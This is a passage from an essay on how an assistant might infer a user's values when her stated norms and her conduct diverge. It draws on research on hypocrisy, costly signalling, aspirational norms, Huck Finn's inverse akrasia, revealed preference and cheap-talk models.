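| Teacher warns students about smoking but smokes | 39 | 71 | 90 |

Students were more likely to call people hypocrites when those people had lied, but many also used the word for people who hid nothing. When a woman secretly had sex outside marriage despite thinking it wrong, 99 percent called her hypocritical if she had shared that view with others, and 70 percent did even if she had kept it to herself.

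Weakness of will excused some people but not others. Only 12 percent condemned an anti-drug campaigner with a severe back injury who gave in to painkillers once, but 46 percent did if she became addicted, and 92 percent did if she had no injury and often took them for pleasure. A priest who preached against adultery resisted a married woman for months and then slept with her once, and 83 percent called him hypocritical. Self-deception lowered the figure in one story and raised it in another.

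The participants were students judging invented characters, and Alicke and colleagues warn that older people or people elsewhere may differ. Still, the results are a good reason for a learner not to infer that someone lied just because others call them a hypocrite.

### Batson's coin

The psychologist Daniel Batson designed a series of experiments that gave people a chance to look fair without being fair. In the first study of *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), each participant assigned one of two tasks to themselves and the other to another person. One task offered a chance to win a raffle prize, and the other was dull and earned nothing extra. Participants chose alone, and the researchers told them that the other person wouldn't know anybody had chosen. Sixteen of 20 took the better task, although only one said afterwards that this was moral.

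In the next study, the researchers also suggested flipping a coin as a fair way to decide, and 10 of the 20 participants did so. A fair coin should have given about five of these ten the better task, but nine took it. If all ten had obeyed the coin, the chance of nine or more getting the better task would have been about 1 percent, so some of them almost certainly didn't obey it.

The coin flip also seems to have eased their consciences somewhat. Sie (2015) reports in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* that people who took the better task after flipping rated the morality of their choice at 7.1 out of 9 on average, while those who hadn't flipped rated theirs at 3.6.

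Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, used a coin with labelled sides in case the flippers had confused which side meant what, and the results didn't change. People who had won honestly could also have accounted for the high ratings, but Batson and colleagues later secretly watched the flips, and Sie gives the average rating of those who cheated as 5.6, still higher than the 3.9 from people who took the better task without flipping.

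A mirror in the room did stop the coin flippers from getting the better task more often than chance would predict. Batson's explanation is that people normally avoid comparing their conduct with their standards, and that seeing themselves makes the comparison harder to avoid. But when the researchers used the mirror without first mentioning fairness, some of the excess returned, and four people said that the moral choice was to take the better task themselves, apparently choosing a standard to fit their conduct.

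By contrast, when participants expected the other person to learn how they had decided, 80 percent used the coin, but they still ended up with the better task about as often as before.

Other researchers have found similar behaviour but disagree about whether people are fooling themselves. According to Alicke and colleagues, Valdesolo and DeSteno used a version of Batson's task and found that people who gave themselves the better job thought this fairer than observers did. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* describes three studies with 256 people who played a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. They agreed to let a supposedly fair coin decide only if they could fudge the result. People who had truly convinced themselves they were fair would presumably also have accepted a coin flip they couldn't fudge.

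This is fairly strong evidence that at least some of the cheating is deliberate. Batson's morality ratings don't refute this, because participants gave them to researchers and may again have been trying to look good. The mirror result fits self-deception better, though a mirror could also make people feel that someone is watching.

Sie notes that many of the groups were small, and also raises a more basic objection, that people can endorse the equal-chance rule when asked about morality without accepting it as a rule for everyday life. Suppose two people kneel to pick up a stranger's groceries and notice an expensive bracelet at the same moment. It would be awkward for one to grab it, and tossing a coin seems natural. But if one of them arrives first and finds the bracelet, he doesn't owe the latecomer a coin toss. A participant choosing alone may feel more like the person who got there first,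 until a researcher brings up fairness.

Her objection weakens the claim that participants betrayed their own values. Fudging the coin flips was still dishonest, though, and Sie agrees that people care a lot about appearing moral. A value learner therefore needs to word its questions carefully. If an assistant asks Maya for the *most moral* way to run a family dinner, she may give a norm that she would admire in others but has never tried to live by.

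The same desire to look good produces social desirability bias in surveys. Part of this bias is impression management, a deliberate attempt to control what others think, and part may be self-deception. Anonymity can reduce impression management, but people who have deceived themselves will give the flattering answer on an unsigned form too. An assistant can also become an audience, and if it praises Maya whenever she says she wants less screen time, it rewards her for saying so.

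### Condemnation as a false signal

Maya could gain credit by saying that she never uses her phone at dinner, but she might gain more by complaining about parents who do. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) found that condemning bad behaviour is a more convincing signal of moral goodness than directly claiming to behave well. One likely reason is that a direct claim sounds like boasting, while condemnation seems to be about somebody else.

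If condemnation implies good conduct, a hypocrite's condemnation is a false signal. Jordan and colleagues tested whether this explains why people dislike hypocrites by comparing hypocrites with people who lied outright about their own morality. Participants judged the hypocrites more harshly. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes an online study with 619 participants. In that article, Jordan says that hypocrites gain an undeserved reputation at the expense of the people they condemn.

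The researchers then considered "honest" hypocrites, who condemn something but admit to doing it. Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that people thought them no worse than others who did the same thing and kept quiet. If people mainly disliked inconsistency or weak self-control, the admission shouldn't have helped much. Jordan takes this to mean that false signalling explains all of the dislike of hypocrites.

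That may be compatible with Alicke and colleagues' results, even though their students often called candid people hypocritical. Alicke and colleagues asked whether the label applied, while Jordan and colleagues studied how negatively people judged the person. Someone may think a smoking teacher is technically a hypocrite and not hold it against him. "All" is still a strong word for results from short scenarios, and the theory doesn't easily explain why so many students condemned a woman who had never voiced her norm.

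### When a profession carries information

Caplan regards professed norms as mostly cheap talk, words that require no sacrifice and commit the speaker to nothing. But professing a norm sometimes does require a sacrifice, and the theory of costly signals explains when that makes it informative. The economist Michael Spence developed this theory in the 1970s in his work on job applicants' education.

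Let *b* be what a person gains if others believe that she holds a norm. Suppose professing it costs *c*₁ to someone who holds it and *c*₀ to someone who doesn't. Only people who hold the norm will find it worthwhile to profess it if

*c*₁ < *b* < *c*₀.

If both costs are smaller than *b*, everybody professes the norm and an observer learns nothing about who holds it. A high cost alone doesn't reveal who holds the norm either. A $1,000 ticket to a charity dinner mostly shows who has $1,000 if it is equally burdensome for guests who care about the charity and guests who don't.

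People's dislike of hypocrites can make professing a norm riskier for those who break it than for those who keep it, as a reliable signal requires. Suppose a person gains 2 units of approval by condemning phones at dinner and loses 10 if she is exposed as a hypocrite. She risks nothing if she keeps the norm, but if she breaks it and has a 10 percent chance of exposure, she expects to lose 1 unit. Condemning phones still benefits her. If the chance is 50 percent, she expects to lose 5 and does better to keep quiet. Maya's complaints to colleagues who will never see her eat are therefore weaker evidence than the same complaints in front of her children. *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* develops a related idea, that societies object to hypocrisy because they need moral signals to stay reliable.

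But this penalty falls on everyone who breaks the norm, including weak-willed people who sincerely hold it, so condemnation is better evidence of a person's conduct than of her values. A value learner already has a record of Maya's conduct and has to infer whether she wants it to be different.

To tell whether Maya is akratic or praised phone-free dinners only for show, the assistant should look for an arrangement that is more of a burden to someone who doesn't care about such dinners than to an akratic person who does. Holding her notifications every evening for a month would be a relief if she is akratic and a nuisance if her praise was only for show. Her answer to this offer is most informative if her mother-in-law won't find out about it, because otherwise she could accept to win approval. She might still say yes to please the assistant, so, as with the limits on phone apps, keeping the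 arrangement is stronger evidence than accepting it.

### What the audience rewards

Even a wholly insincere profession is informative. If Maya praises phone-free dinners only when her mother-in-law visits, the assistant has evidence that Maya thinks her mother-in-law approves of them. It may also have learned that Maya values her mother-in-law's good opinion, which is a real preference. Maya might like the assistant to hold her notifications on those evenings and let them through on others.

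This has limits. Keeping a phone quiet during a visit is ordinary politeness, but helping a charity director look honest while he steals is not, even if he values his reputation just as much.

The learner also shouldn't assume that the speaker has judged the audience correctly. People tend to discount good deeds done in public, and Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) tested whether people expect their own deeds to be discounted this way, in four studies with 2,511 participants. The first found no difference in how morally good people expected to look. In the next two, people expected their own public good deeds to seem more principled than observers judged the same kind of deed by someone else to be. Maya's mother-in-law may therefore be less impressed than Maya expects. If everyone at the table is professing the norm to impress the others, the family may seem to share a norm that few of them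 privately hold.

Audiences can also reward a stricter norm than anyone believes in. In *On being honest about dishonesty* (2023), Huppert and colleagues studied people who take nuanced positions on lying and concluded that people are penalised socially for hypocrisy, but more so for admitting to moral nuance. If the same is true of phones, Maya may say "never at the table" when she believes "not usually, and not for long". A learner that took "never" literally would overestimate the gap between her norm and her behaviour, and would enforce a rule nobody wanted.

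### Sincere signals and hypocrites who are right

A person who professes a norm for approval may still be sincere. A vegetarian who tells her friends about her diet may enjoy their admiration and still care about animals. Their admiration helps explain why she talks about her diet, but it doesn't show that what she says is false.

Social reward makes professing a norm weaker evidence of holding it, because it gives people who don't hold the norm a reason to profess it too. Suppose half of all parents care about phone-free dinners. Without any reward, 90 percent of those who care say so, and 10 percent of the others do, so a parent who professes the norm has a 90 percent chance of holding it. Now suppose that approval raises the two figures to 95 and 60 percent. The chance falls to 95/(95 + 60), or about 61 percent, which is still above the original 50 percent. If everybody professed the norm,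 the chance would return to 50 percent, and professing it would be no evidence either way.

By the same reasoning, unpopular statements are useful evidence of what someone values. Bartel borrows an example of a teenager who pretends to enjoy violence so that a gang will accept him. If another member tells the gang that he hates fighting, he risks his place in it, and very few people who like fighting would have a reason to say that. A learner should give Maya's words more weight when she defends phone-free dinners to friends who find the idea ridiculous than when she says the same thing to her mother-in-law.

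Whether the norm is a good one is a separate question. In Bartel's example, a parent who smokes scolds the children for smoking. The parent's conduct is irrational, but the advice is good and the children should follow it. *Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, argues that a speaker's failure to follow her own advice is only weak evidence against it. Its author has no driving licence and hesitates to recommend getting one, although not having one is almost irrelevant to whether somebody else should get one.

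A commenter objects that people often have self-serving motives for giving advice. Someone who urges others to do something difficult gains status as its champion, even if he avoids the effort of doing it himself. The post's author later concedes part of this. When people are arguing over what the rules should be, a hypocrite can promote a rule that benefits him and harms others, and his failure to follow it is fairly strong evidence against the rule.

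This is a sensible distinction for a value learner to adopt. A manager who says everyone should answer email at midnight, but never does so himself, has probably revealed what he wants from his staff. He hasn't shown that he values the rule for himself, or that it is good for anyone else. His assistant could ask whether he would accept the rule if it applied to him. The smoking parent might well welcome a rule that kept cigarettes out of the house, but the manager would probably look for an exemption.

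Maya may not be seeking undeserved credit. She might tell her mother-in-law that phones don't belong at dinner, but admit that her own was on the table all week and add that the family is trying to break the habit by the summer.

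## Aspirational norms, and conduct better than the norm professed

An aspirational norm is a standard that someone sincerely holds as a goal but doesn't expect to meet yet. When Maya told her mother-in-law that the family hopes to break the habit by the summer, she admitted that she isn't keeping her norm and doesn't expect to for some months. Her lapses this week fit what she said, so they are no sign that she was insincere.

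### Duties and ideals

In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Fuller (1969) distinguishes a morality of duty from a morality of aspiration. Duties are the basic rules people need in order to live together, such as the rule against killing, and anyone who breaks one has done wrong. Aspiration concerns the best that people are capable of, and someone who doesn't reach it has fallen short without doing wrong. Fuller borrows Adam Smith's comparison of duties to the rules of grammar and ideals to critics' advice on how to write beautifully.

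Fuller imagined a scale running from the most basic duties to the highest ideals, with a pointer marking where duty ends, and thought that much moral argument is about where to put the pointer. Van der Burg explains in *The Morality of Aspiration* that moral reasons weaken towards the top of the scale, becoming less binding, vaguer and more dependent on each person's interpretation. Giving to the poor falls in the middle, because people have good reason to do it but must largely decide for themselves how much to give and to whom.

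A value learner therefore needs to know roughly where Maya's norm falls on this scale before it counts her lapses. People sometimes misplace their own norms to suit themselves. Van der Burg mentions a worry that when trade treaties mix obligations with aspirations, states may start to treat their obligations as mere aspirations. An official who takes bribes can't excuse himself by saying that he is working towards honesty. An assistant could make the opposite mistake by enforcing an ideal as if it were a rule.

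An aspiration also differs from a resolution in Holton's sense, which someone breaks on the day she gives in too easily. Maya's hope for the summer doesn't commit her to anything tonight, although she may make resolutions along the way. An aspirant has a reason to take steps that nobody will see, while someone who is pretending has little reason to, because she wants other people to believe that she is trying.

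### Values a person has only begun to grasp

Some people who are trying to change already know what they want. Someone who values her health, for example, might join a gym hoping she will come to like exercise. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls this self-cultivation and reserves "aspiration" for trying to acquire a value one doesn't yet fully grasp.

If Maya already loves long conversations with her children and her phone keeps interrupting them, she is cultivating herself. But suppose she grew up eating in front of the television and gets bored at the table after ten minutes. If she has noticed that other families seem to enjoy something at dinner that she doesn't, and wants to find out what it is, she is an aspirant in Callard's sense.

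Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson to show why it is puzzling that anyone could do this rationally. If the new value follows from values Maya already has, she is only working out the implications of who she already is. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how acquiring it could be her own doing. Callard answers that an aspirant acts on a reason with two sides. One side appeals to her as she is now. For Maya, this might be that her daughter will stop complaining. Only the person she is trying to become can fully see the other side, and her efforts succeed or fail by that later person's standards.

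*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that her account splits a single motive into an ordinary reason the person has and an aspirational reason she lacks. It also objects that the account leaves out people who go deeper into something simply because it already interests them. The criticism is fair, since Maya may have mildly enjoyed a few good evenings and want more of them.

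On either account, neither her conduct nor her words fully express the value. Her conduct still reflects her boredom and some clumsy attempts to overcome it. She may be using a phrase she picked up elsewhere, such as "quality time", because she can't yet describe from experience what is good about it. A learner that took "no phones" to be her whole aim might produce a dinner where everyone sits in silence.

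According to Callard, an aspirant identifies only partly with the outlook she is trying to acquire. Asking which desire she endorses, as one could ask Frankfurt's two addicts, may therefore not help.

A later chapter of the same book, *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, adds that people can come to appreciate a value only if there is something to appreciate. Someone working hard to become a gangster is therefore not aspiring, because that life has no value for him to discover. So a learner can measure whether Maya is changing, but to classify the change as aspiration in Callard's sense, it must first judge that family conversation is worth having.

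### What ethicists say about meat

Many people profess a strict norm but don't seem to move towards it at all. Professors of ethics are a good group to check for this, since they think about norms for a living. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 of them, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments, on eight moral issues that included voting, charity and vegetarianism.

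Schwitzgebel (2018), in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, reports on a questionnaire that asked professors how morally good or bad it is to eat the meat of mammals regularly. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated it as bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the professors outside philosophy. When asked later whether they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, 37 percent of the ethicists said they had, as did 38 percent of respondents overall, with no statistically detectable difference between the groups.

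These figures alone don't prove that any ethicist acted against their own view, because the 37 percent who ate meat could all belong to the 40 percent who didn't condemn it. But then more than nine in ten of the ethicists who didn't condemn meat must have eaten it that evening. If professors outside philosophy ate meat at about the overall rate, and those who condemned it also abstained, just under half of the rest would have eaten it. It is hard to see why ethicists who don't object to meat would eat it about twice as often as other professors who don't object to it.

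The blog post *Meat Philosophy* quotes more direct evidence from the survey report. Among respondents who sometimes ate mammal meat, 32 percent said that doing so was bad. Among people who weren't vegetarians, moral views seemed to have little if any relationship to how much meat they ate.

Schwitzgebel says that he and Rust found much the same across nineteen measures of behaviour, including littering and keeping in touch with one's mother. Ethicists weren't uniformly less consistent than their colleagues either. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, a draft of the survey report, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) found that ethicists' views matched their behaviour most closely on voting and least on charitable giving.

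The meat question covers one self-reported meal, and someone can object to eating meat regularly without objecting to eating it occasionally. Schwitzgebel also mentions later evidence that German-speaking philosophers may eat less meat than other people. Still, if the ethicists generally lived by their stated views, the large difference in opinion should have produced some difference in what they reported eating at dinner.

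### Aiming for the middle

As an explanation, Schwitzgebel suggests that most people aim to be about as morally good as their peers. He imagines Max, an ethics professor who tells his students that the arguments against eating meat are sound, answers every objection they raise, and then eats a cheeseburger in the cafeteria. Max now thinks less of nearly everyone's conduct, including his own, but he eats meat because his colleagues do.

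Some evidence suggests that people take their standards from those around them. Schwitzgebel cites an experiment at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues rotated signs at the start of the paths. When a sign asked visitors not to remove petrified wood, 1.7 percent took some, compared with 8 percent when the sign said that many past visitors had removed wood.

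But even then, 92 percent took nothing, so most visitors could have been following an absolute rule against theft. Schwitzgebel concedes this, adds that researchers have questioned whether many findings of this kind replicate, and offers the idea as a conjecture. Another problem with the idea is that people tend to think they are morally better than average, and someone who believed that and was aiming for the middle could relax.

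If Schwitzgebel is right, a strict professed norm can be a sincere opinion about morality without being the speaker's aim. Max isn't pretending, and he isn't an aspirant, since he isn't trying to change. He may not be akratic either, because he may never have concluded that giving up meat would be best for him, all things considered. An assistant that cancelled his cheeseburger would be enforcing an aim he never adopted. But the assistant would also be wrong to conclude that he doesn't care about animals, since he might well be glad to go along if the whole cafeteria gave up meat.

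This resembles the vote-buy gap, except that Max would respond to his peers' example rather than to the larger effect of acting together. An assistant could test this conjecture by telling him, truthfully, that many of his colleagues have stopped eating meat, and seeing whether he stops too. But he might stop because he takes their conduct as evidence about what is right, so the test isn't decisive.

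Learning how others behave can also make people behave worse. Schwitzgebel cites studies suggesting that households may increase their energy use when they learn that they use less than their neighbours. If Maya's assistant tells her that most parents look at their phones every night, she may stop trying to avoid it.

### When the conduct is better than the norm

Max's norm may be better than his conduct, but a professed norm can also be worse than the conduct. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses the best-known example, from Mark Twain's novel. Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience torments him, because everyone he knows has taught him that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him escape is theft. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off for shore in a canoe. Jim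 calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. When two men hunting runaway slaves ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white, he tries to tell the truth, can't do it, and says that the man is white.

Huck thinks he has been weak and wicked. Philosophers call his case inverse akrasia, because he does the right thing against his own judgement. The usual response to akrasia is to treat the person's norm as their real value and their conduct as a lapse. An assistant that responded to Huck this way would help him return Jim to slavery.

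On Bennett's reading, all of Huck's reasons are on the side of conscience. He has arguments about property and what he owes Miss Watson, and against them only a feeling for Jim that makes him sick at the thought of turning Jim in. Huck's sympathy is better than his principles, and Bennett thinks he should have revised the principles in light of it. But Huck can't imagine any morality except the one he was taught, so he decides to give up on morality and do whatever comes handiest.

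The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that an act has moral worth when the person is responding to the features that make it right, whether or not he recognises them as moral reasons. A study guide from Oxford University Press frames her question as whether Huck is a bad boy who does good by accident or a good boy with imperfect moral knowledge. The second description fits better if Huck can't betray Jim because he has come to see him as a person like himself, since he is then responding to the reason that matters even though his moral judgement is mistaken.

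Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self*, add that how much praise someone deserves for an act depends on how deeply its motives are integrated into their personality. If Huck is kind to Jim throughout the journey, a learner can infer that his refusal to betray Jim probably expresses something lasting. It would learn much less about Huck from the refusal if he had only lost his nerve in front of two armed strangers. But a lifelong prejudice can be as deeply integrated as a lifelong kindness, so this test shows that a motive really belongs to someone, not that it is good.

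According to *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012), which defends Huck, James Montmarquet argues that Huck doesn't deserve praise, because he doesn't believe he should help Jim and so can't be acting on that belief. A learner doesn't need to settle this dispute to decide what to help Huck do.

### Who can recognise inverse akrasia?

A more serious problem for a learner is that people can recognise such a case only if they already know the right answer. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) describes inverse akrasia as a case in which someone has faulty moral knowledge, fails to act on it, and so does the right thing. To apply that description, one has to know that the person's moral view is faulty. Bennett acknowledges that by a "bad morality" he means only one whose principles he deeply disapproves of, and he points out that nobody can coherently say this about their own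 morality.

A learner that had learned the norms of Huck's Missouri would therefore have seen Huck as an ordinary weak-willed boy, and the pattern of his behaviour wouldn't have corrected that view. Bennett also describes a mother whose sick child screams and clings to her when the doctor comes. If she gives in to pity and keeps the doctor away, her feelings override her judgement, as Huck's do, but in her case the judgement was probably right.

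Bennett advises checking principles against sympathies by looking closely at what the principles lead to. The poet Wilfred Owen went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, and what he saw there made him nearly a pacifist. A learner could borrow this method by asking which side of a conflict the person would still favour if they knew more. Once her child recovered, the mother would probably be glad she had let the doctor in. Huck's case is less clear. When he hears that Jim plans to free his wife and children, by stealing them if necessary, he is horrified and resolves to turn Jim in, but Jim's gratitude then weakens Huck's resolve.

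The method can also fail completely. Another of Bennett's examples is Heinrich Himmler, who knew what the mass murder he directed involved and seems to have suffered physically from the strain, yet still believed duty required him to overcome his compassion. Bennett also does not think people should always act on sympathy. He believes a soldier in the Second World War could rightly have gone on fighting despite the horrors he saw.

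Jim plainly wants to be free, and Huck's values are not the only ones that bear on what should happen to him. A learner that gives weight to the wishes of everyone affected would help him escape, even if it misread Huck. But Huck's town denied that Jim's wishes counted, so the learner must get the moral premise that they do count from somewhere other than Huck's words or his neighbours' conduct.

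### Direction, rate and help

Even when a learner can't yet determine exactly what someone values, it can record how the person's conduct and professed norms change. Maya's conduct may be moving closer to her norm. Max's conduct may stay the same until his colleagues change. Huck gives up his norm. The learner therefore has to track both words and conduct over time, because a shrinking gap between them may mean that someone is either living up to a norm or abandoning it.

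The rate of change matters too. Suppose Maya picks up her phone at 18 of the first 20 dinners, 15 of the next 20 and 10 of the 20 after that. On the Boltzmann assumption, β times the difference in reward between picking it up and leaving it falls from about 2.2 to 1.1 to 0. A learner that pools all 60 dinners counts 43 pickups, or 72 percent, and lets tonight's notifications through. A learner that extends the trend predicts only about 5 pickups in the next 20 dinners. That learner should be cautious with shorter records, because a fall from 18 to 16 could easily be chance.

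If Maya says "by the summer" for five years and her record never changes, she probably isn't working towards the norm, though she may still sincerely hold it as an ideal. Van der Burg argues that professionals always fall short of their ideals, because nobody can fully achieve an ideal like good health care. A doctor may want to keep such an ideal in mind without wanting someone to manage her progress towards it. Similarly, Maya may only want her assistant to agree that phones spoil dinners.

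The assistant can ask her once, in private, whether she would like it to hold her notifications, send her a weekly count, or do nothing. If she chooses the last option, it should leave her phone alone and not conclude that she never cared.

If Maya does want help, the assistant should keep in mind Callard's point that other people can assist an aspirant but usually can't do the work for her. Locking every phone in the house at seven would make dinners phone-free, but it wouldn't teach Maya what is good about such dinners. The assistant could suggest one phone-free dinner a week and ask her afterwards how it went. She might reply that the best part was when her son took out his phone to show everyone a photograph, and they talked about it for an hour.

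## The case for trusting behaviour and treating stated norms as cheap talk

Many economists would tell Maya's assistant to ask fewer questions and look at the record. On eighteen evenings out of twenty she could have left her phone alone and she picked it up, while saying that dinners should be phone-free has cost her nothing. Their argument has three premises:

1. A choice has a cost, because taking one option means giving up another.
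2. Saying what one wants, or what people ought to do, usually costs nothing.
3. People report their values more accurately when a false report would cost them something.

If a choice counts as a kind of report, then choices are better evidence of what people value than statements are. Surveys that overstate what people will pay for cage-free eggs fit this reasoning, and a company that ranks its feed by clicks relies on much the same idea.

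### Preferences without psychology

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to explain what consumers buy without mentioning utility, which nobody could observe. He replaced it with a consistency rule that economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded pears, she must not buy pears when she could have afforded the apples. Hendrik Houthakker later extended the rule to chains of choices, so that someone who picks apples over pears and pears over plums must not pick plums over apples.

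Samuelson was at first happy to do without utility. But according to the philosopher Beck, after Houthakker showed that the stronger rule had all the implications of the older utility theory, Samuelson said he had always wanted a theory with those implications and firmer observable foundations. His attempt to abolish utility had led to a way of calculating it from choices. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly infers rewards from behaviour.

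If Maya's twenty dinners were all alike, her choices violate the weak axiom, because she usually picked up the phone but twice left it alone. The Boltzmann model accommodates this by treating the less frequent choice as random error, which makes the two evenings when Maya kept her norm the mistakes. Even perfect consistency wouldn't establish what she values, since someone who lapses every night and regrets it every morning satisfies both axioms.

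In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy offered a way to reconcile regret with trust in behaviour. Their theory of rational addiction explains regret without supposing that people choose badly. In their theory, people look ahead and discount the future consistently, but what they consume today changes what they will want tomorrow. Past smoking makes a smoker's life worse overall but makes her next cigarette worth more to her.

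Suppose a day without cigarettes is worth 0 to someone who has never smoked. For a habitual smoker, a day with cigarettes is worth −1 and a day without them is worth −4. She can sincerely say she wishes she had never started and still be right to smoke today, if today is all that matters. Her wish doesn't conflict with her behaviour, because never having started is no longer one of her options.

It is harder to explain why she doesn't quit. If withdrawal lasts 30 days, she loses 3 units a day for a month by quitting and then gains 1 unit a day for good. If she discounts consistently, quitting is worthwhile unless a month's delay cuts the value of a benefit by more than a quarter. Someone that impatient would value a benefit a year away at about 3 percent of the same benefit today, and would probably not save for a holiday. If withdrawal were worse, a more patient person could reasonably carry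 on, but the theory still tends to explain weakness of will as extreme impatience.

A consistent addict would also have no use for a commitment device, yet most participants in the screen-time experiment kept one for weeks. One commenter on a blog post by Caplan (2007) admired the theory but conceded that it doesn't seem to explain periodic binges.

The case for trusting behaviour is stronger when people merely change their plans. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) examine experiments that ask people to choose in advance and then again later. They assume that each person has a favourite option and likes others less the further they are from it. Under that assumption, if people may have learned something relevant between the two choices, only one kind of result can rule out consistent preferences. Someone who orders a salad for next Tuesday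 may switch to a burger on the day because she had a long morning, so the switch alone doesn't show that she was weak.

### A free message can still be informative

Cheap talk can still carry information. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that the amount it can convey to a listener who will act on it depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's.

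Suppose an employee knows how long a job will take, and any length from 0 to 10 days is equally likely. Her manager doesn't, and sets the deadline after hearing from her. He wants the deadline to match the job exactly, while she wants one spare day. If he believed her exact figures, she would add a day to each, so he can't believe them.

He can believe something vaguer. Suppose she says "short" when the job needs less than 3 days and "long" when it needs more. When he hears "short", he sets a deadline of 1.5 days, the average for such jobs, and for "long" he sets 6.5. If the job needs 2 days, she would like 3, and 1.5 is closer to that than 6.5 is, so she truthfully says "short". If it needs 4 days, she would like 5, so she truthfully says "long". Neither can do better by departing from this pattern.

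If she wants *b* spare days, the two-word code needs a different dividing line *c*. At that line she must be indifferent between the two deadlines, so her ideal, *c* + *b*, lies halfway between *c*/2 and (*c* + 10)/2. This gives

*c* = 5 − 2*b*.

If she wants 2.5 spare days or more, no dividing line works, and the manager learns nothing from her. The fewer spare days she wants, the finer the categories they can use. If she wants none, she can tell him the exact figure and he can believe it.

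When Maya tells her assistant to hold her notifications from seven to eight, she has very little reason to mislead it, because a false instruction would spoil her own evening. The same words are much less reliable when she says them to her mother-in-law, whose approval she wants.

Some instructions to an assistant do give the speaker a reason to mislead it. If a household thermostat averages the temperatures that two people request, and Maya wants 20 degrees while her husband asks for 22, she should ask for 18 to get it. If her employer can read what she tells the assistant, she has a reason to sound industrious. Shared interests remove the motive to mislead, but she can still be wrong. Crawford and Sobel assume that the speaker knows the truth, and Maya may sincerely misjudge how she will feel without her phone.

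Another reason not to dismiss Maya's words comes from Crawford and Sobel's model, in which one possible outcome is always that the listener ignores every message and the speaker, knowing this, has no reason to make any of them accurate. If an assistant treated Maya's instructions as worthless, she might stop taking care over what she told it, and it would then be right to ignore her.

### Does the drinker want to stop?

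Caplan distrusts what people say more than most economists do. He imagines a man who loses his wife and children because of his drinking. People pity the man if he says he was a fool, but they are horrified if he says he likes whiskey better than his family. He can keep drinking either way, so he has good reason to say he wants to change. Caplan thinks that much, and perhaps most, of what people say about self-control is social desirability bias.

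Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, proposes a "gun-to-the-head test" to separate what people can't do from what they don't want to do. A paralysed man can't walk even at gunpoint, but an alcoholic who puts down the glass at gunpoint was able to stop all along and preferred not to. Milder incentives often work too. Caplan cites research showing that hard drug use is quite sensitive to price, and that many heavy users will quit entirely for a moderate payment.

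Offering someone money to abstain is a good test for compulsion. If someone offered Maya $1,000 to leave her phone in the drawer tonight, she would surely do it, so her assistant can conclude that she is able to. But Davidson's definition of akrasia already requires that she acts freely, so showing that she could have done otherwise confirms part of that diagnosis.

Caplan's other evidence is that few people pay for help with self-control. The website stickK lets users stake money that they lose if they miss a goal. In 2007 he predicted that it would remain a niche business, and in 2014 he reported on Econlib that it had. At the time, the site advertised about $17 million at stake and 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked, which he considered tiny by national standards. He argued that smokers who won't take a weekly cheek swab to keep themselves honest can't care very much about quitting.

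That conclusion is hasty, because someone who expects to fail has a good reason not to bet on success, as the gym contracts showed. Limits on phone apps, which put no money at risk, were much more popular.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, answered Caplan in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009). He wrote that when he procrastinated, he never consciously thought that he preferred Reddit to studying and would pretend otherwise. He had also tried techniques against procrastination without telling anybody, which would make little sense if he only wanted to impress others.

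A cynic can reply that he had fooled himself first, because people who believe their own claims are more convincing. But Alexander argued that the cynical theory then describes the same mind as the naive theory that people really do want to change. In both theories, the words come from the conscious mind and the conduct from the unconscious mind, and the only difference is which preference counts as real.

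Alexander is right about self-deceived people, but a plain liar's private conduct can expose him. If the drinker knows that he prefers whiskey, he won't pour it down the sink when nobody is watching. Once a learner has ruled out lying, the remaining question is which part of the person deserves help. Alexander's example is a wealthy liberal who belongs to environmental organisations but drives a gas-guzzling SUV and is too lazy to sort her recycling. An assistant built on the naive theory would remind her about the recycling, while one built on the cynical theory might help her stop feeling guilty. Alexander sided with the conscious mind because it can reason and consider morality.

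### Urges, goals and a man with shingles

Caplan and Alexander's later exchange was about psychiatry. Caplan holds that most mental illnesses are unusual preferences, whereas physical illnesses limit what people can do. *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (Alexander, 2015) describes an alcoholic who gets sober and attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, then binges after a terrible day, attempts suicide out of shame, and goes back to the meetings. If he had preferred drinking all along, his sobriety, the meetings and the suicide attempt would have to be parts of an implausibly elaborate lie to cover one night of drinking.

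Caplan answered in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* that nobody need be lying deliberately. People who turn down a party say "I can't come" when they mean they don't want to, and they don't experience this as deception. He also granted that people often wish they had different preferences and feel real remorse. But he noted that Judas hanging himself after betraying Jesus doesn't show that Judas was ill.

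This may be a good point about illness, but a value learner can accept it and still have most of what it needs. If the drinker sincerely wishes he didn't prefer to drink, his words are evidence of something he wants, whatever a doctor should call his condition. Caplan asked whether Alexander would treat a patient any differently if the patient said he was tired of his self-destructive preferences. An assistant probably shouldn't treat a user differently for putting it that way.

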